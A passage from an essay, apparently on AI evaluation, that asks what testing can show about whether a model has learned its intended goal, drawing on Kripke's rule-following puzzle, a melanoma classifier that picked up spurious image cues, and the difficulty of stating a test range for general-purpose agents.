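| It does the task within a stated range | Random tests from that range | It may fail outside the range |
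| It would still do the task if irrelevant conditions changed | Tests that vary those conditions | Nobody may have varied the one that matters |
| An internal representation of the goal guides its choices | Experiments that alter the representation | Researchers may have misidentified what it represents |

None of these would satisfy Kripke's sceptic, but neither would anything a person could do. Teachers still reasonably conclude that pupils understand addition after seeing them do a limited number of sums, because teachers know how children usually learn and what mistakes they make, and no child has been found to use quaddition. People have much less experience of how networks go wrong, and some of that experience is alarming. The same number of correct answers is therefore weaker evidence about a network than about a child.

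For many purposes, it is enough that a system behaves well on a stated range of inputs. A hospital doesn't need to know what a skin classifier has learned if it reliably finds melanomas in the kinds of picture the hospital takes. Testers can draw random cases from a fixed range and use the 3/n bound, and staff can reject pictures that fall outside that range.

But the range has to include the conditions that matter. The range "dermoscopic images of suspicious lesions" would have covered pictures with ink and scale bars, and the developers would have had to know about those cues to exclude them. A random sample from actual use would at least include such pictures as often as the clinic takes them, even if no one had noticed the cues.

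It is much harder to state a range for a general-purpose agent, because its users can ask for almost anything and connect it to other software. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, point out that influential benchmarks score a model's outputs on fixed inputs. Developers could restrict the agent to tasks and tools they have tested, but that would remove much of the reason for building a general one. Otherwise, they have to predict its behaviour in situations they haven't tested, which requires knowing something about its goal.
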